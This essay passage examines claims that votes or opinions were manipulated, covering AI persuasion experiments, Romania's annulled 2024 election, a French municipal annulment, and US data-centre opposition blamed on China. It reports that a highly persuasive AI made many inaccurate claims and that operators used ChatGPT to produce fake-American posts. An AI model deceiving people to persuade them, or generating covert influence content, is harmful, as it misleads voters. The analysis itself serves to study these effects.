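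Parts of this experiment have already been run. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people who saw a label identifying their partner as an AI moved by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 for those who saw no label. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between an AI that claimed to be human and one that said it was an AI. Concealing that the partner is an AI therefore seems to add little persuasion. Concealing an intention to persuade may add more, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing it reduced persuasion. But concealment cannot explain all of the persuasion, because the Americans who discussed Harris and Trump with an AI still moved even though, according to Nature Asia (2025), they knew it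 would try to persuade them.

People's own reports of whether they felt manipulated would be poor evidence, given how badly participants in the 2026 experiments spotted inaccurate claims. Geuss's rule accounts for this by counting only the answers people give once they have the knowledge they lacked. But the original influence may still affect those answers, because false claims often continue to shape what people think after they accept a correction.

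No experiment can remove the need for a standard of fairness, either. Someone has to decide which objections a fair account of the detention law would include, and the law's supporters and opponents will give different lists. The experimenter can reduce this problem by letting each side choose its own best objections.

### What it would take to reverse a 58 to 42 vote

Suppose the detention law goes to a referendum after the government's campaign and wins by 58 per cent to 42. A critic says the campaign decided the result. The critic is right only if the campaign changed enough votes to cover the margin.

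Each voter who switches from no to yes changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. The law won by 16 points, so to have decided the result, the campaign would have had to switch more than 8 of every 100 voters, or about one in seven of those who voted yes. This is a net figure, so if the letters also annoyed 3 of every 100 voters into voting no, they would have had to win over more than 11. If the campaign changed nobody's mind but brought out supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home, those supporters would have had to make up more than 16 of every 100 votes cast.

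Multiplying the share of voters the campaign reached by its average effect on them gives an estimate of its overall effect. The table does this for five effects, assuming that each one-point rise in average support means one more yes voter per hundred people reached. The result has to exceed 8.

| Assumed effect on the people reached | 10% of voters reached | 50% reached | All reached |
|---|---|---|---|
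| 1 point (a generous figure for political advertising) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 points (AI on policy, five to ten months later) | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 2.5 points (AI on presidential candidates) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 9.4 points (AI on policy, average condition in 2025) | 0.94 | 4.70 | 9.40 |
| 15.9 points (AI on policy, estimated maximum in 2025) | 1.59 | 7.95 | 15.90 |

Only two of the fifteen combinations reverse the result, and in both the government holds a conversation with every voter. To reverse the result, the campaign would have to reach just over half the electorate with the maximum effect, or about 85 per cent with the average effect, and do so shortly before the vote. With an effect of 2.5 points, it could not reverse the result even if it reached every voter.

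The assumption about points and votes is the weakest part of this calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. If only people who already support the law become more enthusiastic, average support rises but no votes change. If many people sit just below the midpoint of the scale, a small push could change a great many votes. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, which is closer to a count of votes. If voters would have split almost evenly without the campaign, the government had to convert about 16 per cent of the law's opponents. At a conversion rate of 48 per cent, it could do that by talking to a third of them.

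This result is much less comforting than the one in the table. But the figure is too high as an estimate for a referendum, because some people cross the midpoint whenever they answer the same survey question twice, and a few supporters may have moved the other way. It was also measured only minutes after a paid conversation. The critic's claim is still not absurd, but it requires a campaign that has long, one-sided conversations with a large part of the electorate just before the vote, and a campaign on that scale would be hard to miss.

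A court that annuls an election over online influence, as Romania's did in 2024, has to consider how close the result was as much as how the influence worked. In a vote of 51 to 49, a net switch of just over 1 voter in 100 changes the winner. A campaign that shifted the people it reached by 2.5 points would achieve this if it reached a little more than 40 per cent of voters, though an opposing campaign with the same tools could cancel most of the effect.

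Even if persuasion reversed a vote, a critic who calls the result manipulated still has to say how much of the change came from methods that misled people. Of the most persuasive AI's claims, 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. If every claim, true or false, contributed equally, the false ones would account for about 4.7 of the 15.9 points. If the government's AI had talked to every voter, it would have reversed the vote, but its false claims alone would not have.

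The equal contributions are only an assumption, and the answer also depends on what the AI would have said instead. If it had replaced each falsehood with a true claim, it might have persuaded just as many people, since the number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy. In that case, the falsehoods made almost no difference. But if one false claim about crime produced most of the persuasion, the falsehoods decided the outcome. The referendum result can't settle this, but an experiment that gave one group an honest AI and another an unrestricted one could help.

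Some people will object to counting points because one serious lie is enough to spoil a person's consent. People usually judge a surgeon who tricks a patient this way. In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made about 22 claims in a conversation, of which an average listener heard six or seven inaccurate ones. On this view, nearly everyone who talked to it has a complaint. The government does seem to owe those voters at least a correction. But this does not show that they would have voted differently, because they may have heard the false claims without relying on them.

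### What people assume about others

Outsiders who call a vote manipulated rarely do this arithmetic. Often they rely on a sense that other people are easy to influence. Researchers have studied this sense a good deal, and the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it the third-person effect in 1983. He began with a story from the Second World War, in which Japanese planes dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging Black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but their white officers feared the propaganda would work and withdrew the unit the next day.

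Davison's own evidence was thin. He had such stories and four small surveys in which people mostly thought others were more open to influence than they were themselves. Later researchers tested the idea properly. In 2000, Paul, Salwen and Dupagne pooled 32 studies and found a large average gap between how much people thought media influenced others and how much they thought it influenced themselves. In 2008, Sun, Pan and Shen pooled about a hundred studies and found a smaller but still substantial gap.

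The gap shows that some of these judgements are wrong, since most people can't be harder to influence than most people. People may overestimate the effect on others, underestimate the effect on themselves, or do both, and the gap alone doesn't show which. In 2008 the psychologists Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton gave students conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana to read. The students estimated fairly accurately how far the material would move their classmates, but underestimated how far it had moved them. The third-person effect therefore doesn't prove that fears of manipulation are exaggerated, since critics are sometimes right about the voters and wrong only in thinking themselves immune.

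Fear of misinformation follows the same pattern. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, ran two surveys of 300 people each in Britain and repeated them in the United States. The best predictor of how much danger people saw in online misinformation was how much more vulnerable they thought others were than themselves, especially others they did not know. Believing that society's problems have simple causes was a weak predictor. People who were more worried were also more willing to share alarming stories about misinformation, so the fear can spread much as misinformation does. The surveys show a correlation, and causation may partly run the other way, since someone who has read a great deal about misinformation might reasonably come to think that others fall for it.

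A critic who calls a majority manipulated is judging strangers. He neither knows nor agrees with the voters who supported the detention law, so the easiest explanation may seem to be that they were misled. Davison noticed the same thing about censors, who hardly ever admit that the material they ban has corrupted them.

Researchers could test directly whether observers overestimate how far AI moves people. Before an experiment like the British ones, they could ask judges, journalists and officials to predict how far conversations with the AI would move other people and how far one would move them. The observers could then talk to the AI themselves. Their predictions about strangers might be too high or, since 13.9 points is a large effect by the standards of political persuasion, too low. Until someone does this, a critic's confidence that others were fooled and a voter's confidence that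 she was not are both weak evidence. A comparison with people the campaign did not reach is better evidence than either.

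## Courts that annulled elections over online influence in Romania and France

Judges who rule on a disputed election rarely have such a comparison, and they usually must decide within days. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election, largely because of how one candidate had gained attention on social media. In September 2026 a French tribunal annulled a municipal election in Montargis, a town of 15,000 people, because of an online video. Both courts wanted the voters to choose again, but the French judges had more specific grounds. They could point to a particular accusation and a margin of 59 votes. The Romanian judges quoted no false claim and did not discuss the margin.

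### Twelve days in Romania

Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist who ran without a party, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94 per cent of the vote. He had averaged about 5 per cent in the polls, according to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024). Elena Lasconi of the liberal Save Romania Union came second and was to face him in a run-off on 8 December. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, came third and was eliminated.

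According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), President Klaus Iohannis summoned the Supreme Council of National Defence on 28 November. The council announced that it had seen signs of cyber-attacks on the election, and that one candidate, whom journalists easily identified as Georgescu, had received massive exposure and preferential treatment on TikTok. His videos there did not label him as a presidential candidate, although the rules required it. The council kept its documents secret. On the same day, the Constitutional Court ordered a recount of every ballot for a different reason. Another losing candidate, Cristian Terheș, had alleged fraud in the votes for Lasconi, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s Constitutional Court issues unprecedented ruling to recount all votes cast* (2024).

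The court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. Two days later Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes, and the day after that the court received many new requests to annul the first round (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 6 December the nine judges unanimously annulled the whole election on their own initiative. Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off (International IDEA, *Romania*, 2024), and the judges cancelled those votes too. They ordered the process to start again from candidate registration. Iohannis, whose term should have ended on 21 December, was to stay in office until a successor took the oath.

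Georgescu announced that he would run again. In March 2025 the electoral authority excluded him, and the Constitutional Court upheld the exclusion (Grabenwarter 2026, *The integrity of the democratic process and judicial control*). George Simion, leader of the nationalist Alliance for the Union of Romanians, won the first round of the rerun in May with 41 per cent. He lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, who took 53.6 per cent.

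### Three grounds and a Russian story

Much of the public discussion was about Russia. *Constitutional Court of Romania annuls entire electoral process in presidential elections* (Meilă, 2024) reports that the declassified files described a TikTok campaign backed by a million euros, a state-sponsored cyber-attacker, and Russian "hybrid" actions, meaning mixtures of hacking, sabotage and propaganda.

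The judges gave other reasons. In the text of their ruling, the Curtea Constituțională României's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), they never mention Russia. They come closest in a general remark that neither states nor anyone else should interfere through propaganda or disinformation campaigns. They relied on three breaches:

- One candidate had reported a campaign budget of 0 lei. This contradicted the intelligence notes, and the judges found it hard to square with the size of his campaign.
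- The material promoting him did not carry the markings that Romanian law requires on electoral advertising.
- He had gained from the abuse of social media algorithms and from preferential treatment by the platforms. As his exposure grew, the judges wrote, that of his rivals shrank in direct proportion.

President Dan repeated these grounds at a press conference in Brussels in November 2026. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, he said that Russian influence exists in Romania but "has nothing to do with the annulment". Some people took this as a denial that Russia had interfered at all. The German-language Romanian newspaper ADZ reports that Dan clarified the same day that Russia had tried to manipulate voters, but that the court's legal reasoning did not depend on this.

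Dan's description fits the text of the ruling, though the judges relied partly on notes from the foreign intelligence service. The difference changes what an investigator has to prove. To show that Russia ran the campaign, she has to trace money and accounts to people who have worked hard to hide, whereas a breach of the rules on funding and labels only requires proof that someone paid for advertising and that the candidate did not declare or label it. Foreign origin also does not by itself make influence manipulative. A voter learns something from a true statement even if a Russian agency paid for it, and a Romanian liar can mislead him as easily as a foreign one.

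But many people may have accepted the annulment because they thought it had stopped a Russian operation. Dan had promised an official report on Russian interference and irregularities in campaign financing, but had not published it when he spoke in Brussels. Simion accused him of failing to produce new evidence for nearly two years. If the report never appears, part of the public's support for the annulment will rest on a claim that the court did not make and ordinary people can't check.

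Of the three breaches, missing labels and hidden money are the best evidence that someone manipulated Georgescu's voters, because they could mislead voters about who was talking to them. A young man who sees an influencer praise a candidate may think she is giving her own opinion when someone has paid her. He may also be impressed that a candidate who seems to have no money has become so popular. Unusual exposure is weaker evidence, because a person who sees a candidate's videos twenty times can still judge what the candidate says.

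The judges also wrote that the campaign had "disinformed" voters, but they quoted no false statement from it. Dan said that TikTok had identified 27,000 accounts acting together, while ADZ puts the number at 26,000. Such accounts can make a video look popular and get it shown to more viewers. But as with the Russian posts of 2016, the number of accounts does not show how many votes they changed.

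### The court president's defence and its critics

Simina Tănăsescu was one of the nine judges and later became the court's president. She defended the ruling in an interview covered in Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*. She said it rested on three reasons firmly anchored in the constitution: the campaign had violated voters' right to vote, violated the other candidates' right to be elected, and blatantly ignored the rules on financing. She added that she had never felt direct political pressure.

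She answered the charge of acting late by saying that the court examines some questions about campaigns and their funding only at the end, when it validates the election as a whole. When the declassified documents showed "a spectacular surge in popularity" alongside zero spending, the judges had to look at the case again. This defends the judges fairly convincingly, since they can hardly be blamed for not using documents that were still secret. But it does not explain why the authorities released the documents only on 4 December, when the defence council had discussed them on 28 November, four days before the court confirmed the result. Iohannis summoned the council, declassified the files, and then stayed in office because of the annulment. That gave Georgescu's supporters an obvious reason to suspect bad faith, though it doesn't show that there was any.

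Tănăsescu also said that the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had backed the court's reasons. This goes too far, because the Commission wrote about annulling elections but did not examine the facts in Romania or the court's decision, according to the Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025).

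Both candidates in the cancelled run-off criticised the ruling. Georgescu and two nationalist parties called it a judicial coup, according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, while the National Liberal Party thought it necessary. Lasconi, Georgescu's opponent, called it illegal and accused the judges of "trampling on democracy". Her criticism is harder to dismiss as loyalty to Georgescu, although she had her own interest in the run-off because she might have won it.

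Independent observers were uneasy too. OSW, a Polish research institute, thought the ruling relied on vague evidence and a doubtful procedure, and Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, called it "extreme and deeply concerning". *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) describes the decision as a militant defence of democracy that fits European standards allowing annulment in exceptional cases, but also considers the argument that the judges overreached.

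### What the Venice Commission's standards require

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may annul an election. The Commission answered in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts*, published on 27 January 2025, seven weeks after the Romanian ruling. The Romanian judges could not have consulted the report, but most of its standards come from guidance the Commission had published years earlier. The Commission declined to judge the Romanian case, leaving others to apply the standards to it.

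The Commission says that voters must be able to trust that their vote is final. In its view, a court should annul an election only in very exceptional circumstances, and only if this does less harm than letting the result stand. It also says that candidates and officials should deal with breaches as soon as they occur. In Romania, the Central Electoral Bureau ruled on Georgescu's unlabelled videos during the campaign, and the defence council complained that he had not complied with the ruling. With faster enforcement, the court might not have had to decide whether to annul the election.

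By 6 December the judges had fewer options, but they could have let the run-off go ahead, so that voters who had read about the declassified files could reject Georgescu if they wished. Supporters of the annulment could reply that four days was too short for this, and that the run-off would still have excluded anyone who had unfairly lost a place in it. The judges could also have postponed the run-off while prosecutors checked the files, if Romanian law allowed it. They did not discuss any remedy milder than annulment.

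**A clear power to act.** Courts normally decide cases that others bring, but the Commission accepts that a constitutional court may annul an election on its own initiative. It wants the law to regulate this power clearly and limit it to exceptional circumstances. The power the Romanian judges used was not clearly regulated. They relied on a constitutional clause under which the court ensures that presidential elections follow the proper procedure, and held that it should not be read narrowly. Romania also has a detailed law on annulling presidential elections at a competitor's request, but the Commission remarks that the judges did not mention it.

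Anyone who loses a mandate through an annulment should be able to present evidence and arguments, even when the court acts on its own initiative. The lack of such a hearing is the court's clearest failure by the Commission's standards. The ruling contains no argument from Georgescu, Lasconi or anyone else, and Georgescu complained in Strasbourg that he had had no chance to refute the accusations. The judges were working two days before a run-off, but allowing written replies within 24 hours would have been better than allowing none.

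The Commission says that judges should identify the violations and the evidence precisely, and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. Iohannis had declassified the notes, so the court complied with the letter of this rule. But the notes were still hard to check, because they were the agencies' own summaries. The judges did not say how they had tested them, and left out the agencies' estimate of how much money someone had spent. Much of their ten-page ruling states general principles about democracy.

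The Commission's warning about online support also applies. A candidate does not break a rule merely by being successful on social media, so judges have to ask whether he or his backers broke one in promoting him. The Romanian judges wrote in one paragraph that a candidate had "benefited" from aggressive promotion, and in another made the different accusation that he had manipulated digital technologies himself. They did not say who organised the promotion or what the candidate knew about it.

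The central standard is an effect on the outcome. A court must have genuine and objective doubts about whether the result is correct, but it need not prove that irregularities changed the result, which the Commission thinks would be asking too much. When it acts on its own initiative, it must also explain why it is convinced that the irregularities may have affected the result. Some countries demand more, including Romania, which the Commission lists among those where judges must find an effect more likely than not.

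The Romanian judges wrote that the campaign had distorted the will of the voters, but they did not estimate how many voters it had affected. The official count gives a rough idea of what an estimate would have had to show. Georgescu received 2,120,401 votes, Lasconi 1,772,500 and Ciolacu 1,769,760. Only the first two candidates reach the run-off, so Georgescu's place depended on his lead of 350,641 votes, or 3.8 percentage points, over Ciolacu.

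Without unlawful promotion, Georgescu would have missed the run-off only if it had won him more than 350,641 votes, about one in six of his total, assuming those voters would otherwise have stayed at home or backed minor candidates. If they would instead have divided almost equally between Lasconi and Ciolacu, about 233,000 votes, or one in nine, would have been enough, because each vote he lost would also have gone to a rival.

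An effect of that size is quite possible. Georgescu had been little known, and opinions of an unfamiliar candidate probably move more easily than opinions of Harris and Trump did in the experiments with AI. His vote was also about 18 points above his polling average. But polls can miss a candidate's supporters, and not all of his rise can be attributed to rule-breaking, because he could lawfully have made the same videos if he had labelled them and declared what they cost. The judges did not try to estimate how many fewer people would then have voted for him.

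The case for annulment might have been easier to make by looking at second place. Only 2,740 votes separated Lasconi, in second, from Ciolacu, in third. If Georgescu's campaign took slightly more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it decided who would face him in the runoff. But the same argument would work for almost any other irregularity in the election. A few unlawful posters in one county might also have changed who came second, and nobody would cancel a presidential election over those.

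Nobody could have measured the effect in two days. The Commission accepts that judges cannot easily count the votes lost through breaches of campaign rules, and that the rules would be useless if courts could never act on them. But because no count can support the finding in such cases, it asks judges to explain their reasoning especially clearly, and the Romanian judges gave less explanation than usual.

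The Constitutional Court's decision was final. The Commission's standards allow a constitutional court to be the only court to rule on an election, but the lack of an appeal makes the lack of a hearing more serious. Georgescu turned to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared his complaint inadmissible in February 2025. The three judges did not decide whether the annulment was justified, although many people took their ruling as support for it. They found that the right to free elections in the European Convention covers only the choice of a legislature, and that Romania's president is not part of one. They rejected his complaint about unfair proceedings because it concerned a political right, and his complaints about free expression and association because he had offered no arguments for them.

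In a later case, *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the same court did discuss the effects of disinformation. It accepted that there was credible evidence of Russian interference in British politics but, as Grabenwarter explains, found the effects on voters so uncertain that governments should have wide discretion in how they respond. Britain had responded with inquiries and new laws, and the court found no violation. Because the court cited this uncertainty in favor of a government that had left its election results alone, it would be odd to use it as a reason to presume that a particular campaign had changed a particular result.

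By these standards, the Romanian court chose acceptable grounds for annulling the election, since a serious breach of the rules on money and labels can justify doing so. But the judges did not publish a good case that those grounds were met, though there may well have been one.

### Fifty-nine votes in Montargis

French courts annul municipal elections fairly often, usually without anyone claiming that voters were fooled. *Les élections municipales en passe d'être annulées dans plusieurs grandes communes* (Lemarc, 2026) describes several cases from September 2026. In Noisy-le-Sec, near Paris, the problem was that five candidates on the losing list had left out a handwritten statement of consent. That same month, courts also annulled victories by the left-wing party La France Insoumise in two suburbs of Lyon and by the far-right National Rally in Montargis.

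In Montargis the National Rally's candidate, Côme Dunis, won the second round on 22 March with 34.64 per cent. Bruno Nottin, a communist who led a joint list of the left, had 33.10 per cent, and the outgoing conservative mayor had 32.26. Between the two rounds a video accused Nottin of forging official documents. The accusation was serious for him because he works as a clerk at the town's court. He said the video had 24,000 views, which is more than three times the number of registered voters, though some viewers must have watched it more than once or lived elsewhere.

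A week before the judgment, the public rapporteur, a magistrate who gives the tribunal an independent opinion, recommended annulment. According to Entrevue's *À Montargis, la victoire du RN aux municipales menacée d’annulation*, he reasoned that Nottin had not been able to reply before the vote and that, with a gap of 59 votes, the video might have changed the result. Mediafax's *Justiția franceză anulează victoria extremei drepte la alegerile locale* reports that he also saw the video as a personal attack unrelated to the electoral debate. The National Rally's lawyer answered that nobody could measure the video's effect and that an annulment would set a dangerous precedent.

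On 24 September, the administrative tribunal in Orléans annulled the election. It upheld only one of several complaints, according to Entrevue's *Municipales 2026 : la justice annule la victoire du RN à Montargis* (2026). The tribunal found that the accusation was defamatory and that many people, particularly Dunis, had shared it. According to Boursorama's *Municipales*, it reasoned that a defamatory message can influence some voters and so falsify a result, especially a close one.

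The National Rally said it would appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. An appeal suspends the annulment. By mid-November the press had not reported a decision on an appeal. If the annulment stands, the town must vote again within three months.

The lawyer was right that nobody could measure the effect, but this mattered much less in Montargis than in Romania. Dunis had 1,325 votes and Nottin 1,266. The video decided the election if it led at least 30 people to vote for Dunis instead of Nottin, or if it led at least 60 of Nottin's supporters to stay at home or choose the outgoing mayor. If half of the 3,825 voters saw the video, it needed to switch about one in 64 of them from Nottin to Dunis. To change the result in Romania, the promotion had to account for between one in nine and one in six of Georgescu's votes.

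The specific accusation made the judges' task easier as well. They could read what the video claimed, establish who had shared it, and ask whether Nottin had had time to answer. To consider how people would otherwise have voted, they had to imagine the same campaign without one video, while the Romanian judges had to imagine a whole campaign with different funding, labels and algorithm. The French tribunal also did not have to say anything about how the town's voters think, because a sensible person who hears that a court clerk forges documents, and hears no denial, has a good reason not to vote for him.

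In French law, a statement is defamatory if it attributes a specific act to someone and damages his honour, so a defamatory statement is not necessarily false. The person who made it can defend himself by proving that it is true. But an accusation of forgery can at least be checked, unlike the claim that an algorithm gave a candidate too much attention.

Some irregularities are easier still to assess because judges can count the votes involved. In Évreux, in Normandy, officials had left an envelope of about 100 ballots unwatched. According to Infonormandie's *Évreux : les élections municipales annulées, le maire annonce un recours*, the judges subtracted 100 votes from each of the four lists in turn. In two of the four calculations, the last two council seats went to different lists, so the judges annulled the election. The mayor announced an appeal. Judges cannot subtract the effect of a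 video this way, though the narrow margin in Montargis made an exact figure less necessary.

On 9 November 2026, the Conseil d'État upheld an annulment in a somewhat similar case from Nantua, a small town in eastern France, according to Lyon Mag's *Nantua : le Conseil d'État confirme l'annulation du scrutin* (2026). A list led by Séverine Debus had won by 23 votes after a local entrepreneur published videos that favoured it. So videos by someone other than the candidate can be enough to annul an election when the result is that close.

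This approach gives losing candidates in very close elections a reason to look for any breach, since almost any breach might have been decisive. Thomas Ménagé, a National Rally member of parliament, complained that the Montargis ruling would let any politician get an election annulled. He exaggerated, because the tribunal also required a serious breach, but losing candidates do have an incentive to try. Cérez (2026), in *Municipales 2026, François Piquemal saisit le Conseil d'État*, reports that the losing left-wing candidate in Toulouse has asked the Conseil d'État to overturn the result because of alleged Israeli interference. In Romania, Simion also asked the Constitutional Court to annul the 2025 election, claiming that foreigners had interfered on Dan's side. The judges unanimously refused. If they had explained in 2024 how much interference justifies an annulment, he might have found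 it harder to equate his case with the earlier one.

### A new vote without the winner

A court that annuls an election can leave the decision with the voters by letting the same candidates stand again. Austria did this in 2016, after its constitutional court annulled the second round of a presidential election over mistakes in counting postal votes and the early release of results. Alexander Van der Bellen and Norbert Hofer stood again, and Van der Bellen won again. Ukraine repeated its 2004 run-off between the same two candidates after widespread fraud, and the other candidate won.

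Because Georgescu was barred from the rerun, the 2.1 million Romanians who had voted for him had to choose someone else or stay at home, whatever they thought of the declassified files. Some of them may have felt misled and been glad of a fresh start. Others may have known all about the undeclared money and wanted him anyway, but they could not express that in the rerun. Barring him discounted their approval and also prevented them from giving it again under better conditions, which is close to overriding them.

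One argument for barring a candidate who has cheated is that he risks little by breaking the rules if he can always stand again. Another is that he keeps the fame his unlawful campaign brought him. The Venice Commission says that the authorities should make sure the same problem does not recur in the new election. But the Romanian authorities could have done much of this without excluding anyone, by auditing Georgescu's accounts during the campaign and making TikTok label his videos. The Commission found in 2009 that most of its member states do not bar a candidate whose violations led to an annulment, though a criminal conviction may make him ineligible. The tribunal in Orléans did not bar Dunis, even though it found that he had helped spread the video.

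Barring a candidate should also require stronger proof than holding a new election. If a court annuls an election by mistake, voters can correct most of the damage by choosing the same person again, but they have no such remedy if officials mistakenly bar him. The Commission can therefore accept genuine doubts, without proof, as a reason for a new vote. In its December 2024 ruling, the Romanian court did not exclude Georgescu and left the new electoral bureau to assess all the candidates. But the bureau relied partly on that ruling when it refused to register him. The judges had reached their finding in two days without hearing him. It was arguably just enough to justify a new election, yet it helped to keep him out of that election.

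A criminal conviction would be a good reason to keep Georgescu out of office, but it would not show that anyone had misled his voters in November 2024. In February 2025 prosecutors accused him of several offences, including false statements about his campaign funding, but he had not been convicted when the bureau excluded him. Romania Insider reports that prosecutors were also investigating him for complicity in an attempted coup, which they say the mercenary Horațiu Potra and 21 others initiated after the annulment. They sent that case to trial in September 2025. Georgescu denies wrongdoing.

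The rerun offers a little evidence about those voters. In November 2024 Georgescu and Simion together won 36.8 per cent. In May 2025 Simion alone won 41 per cent in the first round, after months of publicity about TikTok, hidden money and Russia. If unlawful promotion had created most of the demand for a nationalist president, the nationalist share should probably have fallen. However, some people may have voted for Simion out of anger at the annulment, and the other candidates had also changed. Dan's victory does not show that Georgescu would have lost, since he was not on the ballot.

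## American opposition to data centres attributed to China

In Romania and France, the disputed votes had gone to a winning candidate, but opposition can be attributed to manipulation just as easily. In 2026 several American investors and officials said that China was behind public hostility to data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need to train and run their systems.

The charge of manipulation can be more useful to the person making it when it is aimed at opposition rather than approval. A minister whose public support is discredited loses a reason to act, but a developer who gets a council to disregard his opponents has one less obstacle to his project and doesn't have to show that anyone wants it.

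### How opinion moved

Gallup first asked Americans about data centres in March 2026. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 per cent opposed building one for AI in their area, and barely a quarter were in favour. Strong opponents made up 48 per cent of the public. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed it. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant.

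Much of this opposition is new. In August 2025 a poll for Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate, found registered voters evenly split over a data centre near their home. In May 2026 Heatmap's pollsters interviewed 4,118 voters and found 71 per cent against and 21 per cent in favour. The same poll found that 66 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans would support a nationwide halt to construction. By August 2026 opposition to a nearby data centre had reached 75 per cent, a rise of 33 points in a year, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

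Other polls show less hostility. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) puts local opposition at 61 per cent in the early summer, up from 49 per cent in the spring. The consultancy Milltown Partners found 38 per cent in favour of a data centre near their home and 34 per cent against, as reported in Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026). More than a quarter of Milltown's respondents took neither side, compared with very few in Gallup's poll. Milltown probably offered a middle answer that people with weak opinions chose. Opposition is therefore widespread, but some of it may be weakly held.

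### The accusers and their interests

The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor from the television show *Shark Tank*. He was leading Stratos, a plan for a 40,000-acre data centre complex in Box Elder County, Utah. On 4 May 2026 a crowd at a public meeting shouted "Shame!" and "Cowards!" at the county commissioners, who left the room and approved the plan remotely, according to IBTimes UK's *Kevin O'Leary Sued for Allegedly Calling Data Center Critics Chinese Proxies*.

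O'Leary then said on television that his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a left-leaning nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that helps Democratic candidates. Both denied it. KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* recounts that National Public Radio checked the nonprofit's tax filings and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in earlier years. This is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's claim that Beijing was sending millions.

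The people O'Leary accused say he called his claims "irrefutable fact", according to KPCW's *Utahns sue O'Leary, Fox News over 'smear campaign'* (2026). On 25 June he wrote that he had no evidence that China funded any of them. He told a local station that he wrote this after receiving a demand letter (FOX 13 News' *Utah groups sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over false accusations*). A Fox News host apologised on 26 June. The two groups and their founders sued O'Leary and the network in July. Taylor Knuth, a former director of the nonprofit, also sued in October. He said he had left it a month before O'Leary named him and that his job leads had since disappeared (KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*). Fox says it corrected the record on every programme involved and will fight both suits.

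O'Leary's lawyers now argue that no "reasonable viewer" took his statements as fact (Banta, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*). That defence may work in court, but a Utah senator who had shared the claim seems to have believed it. The senator apologised in June, saying "I was duped". In accusing his critics of spreading misinformation, O'Leary had told millions of people something for which he had no evidence.

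Others made vaguer claims. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Gavin Baker, a fund manager, said on a technology investors' podcast that there might be a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. In June Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence. His committee's Republicans were already saying there was "strong evidence" of it, according to *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers* (Scott, 2026).

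O'Leary stood to lose money if the opposition won. Burgum belonged to an administration that was publicly celebrating new data centres. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence that someone without a stake could check, though they don't make the claims false. The third-person effect probably adds to the story's appeal, even for people with no money at stake.

### What OpenAI, X and Alethea found

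Some Chinese interference was real. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their instructions in Chinese and, posing as Americans, produced short comments and comic strips about data centres driving up household electricity bills. Accounts on X, probably fake, then posted these with links to genuine news stories. The operators also uploaded a report on how to build believable accounts that social media companies would not detect.

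This is good evidence that a deceptive operation existed and of who probably ran it. OpenAI also looked for an effect and found "no evidence of meaningful breakout", that is, of the material spreading much beyond the operators' own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations, told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the operators had succeeded.

OpenAI needs data centres and their opponents are a nuisance to it, so it had a reason to prefer finding that the operation had succeeded. This makes its conclusion that the operation failed more credible. But OpenAI was best placed to find operators who used its own product, and could easily have missed a group that wrote its posts with a Chinese model. Its finding that one operation failed therefore doesn't rule out that others succeeded.

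In August X said that it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted against data centres in a way that "could manipulate" a legitimate debate. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, points out that X's owner, Elon Musk, has an AI business that relies on data centres. Even on X's figures, only about one suspect account in a thousand had posted against them. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, likewise told National Public Radio that he had found little such activity, and that Chinese state media seemed keener to promote China's own data centres than to attack America's.

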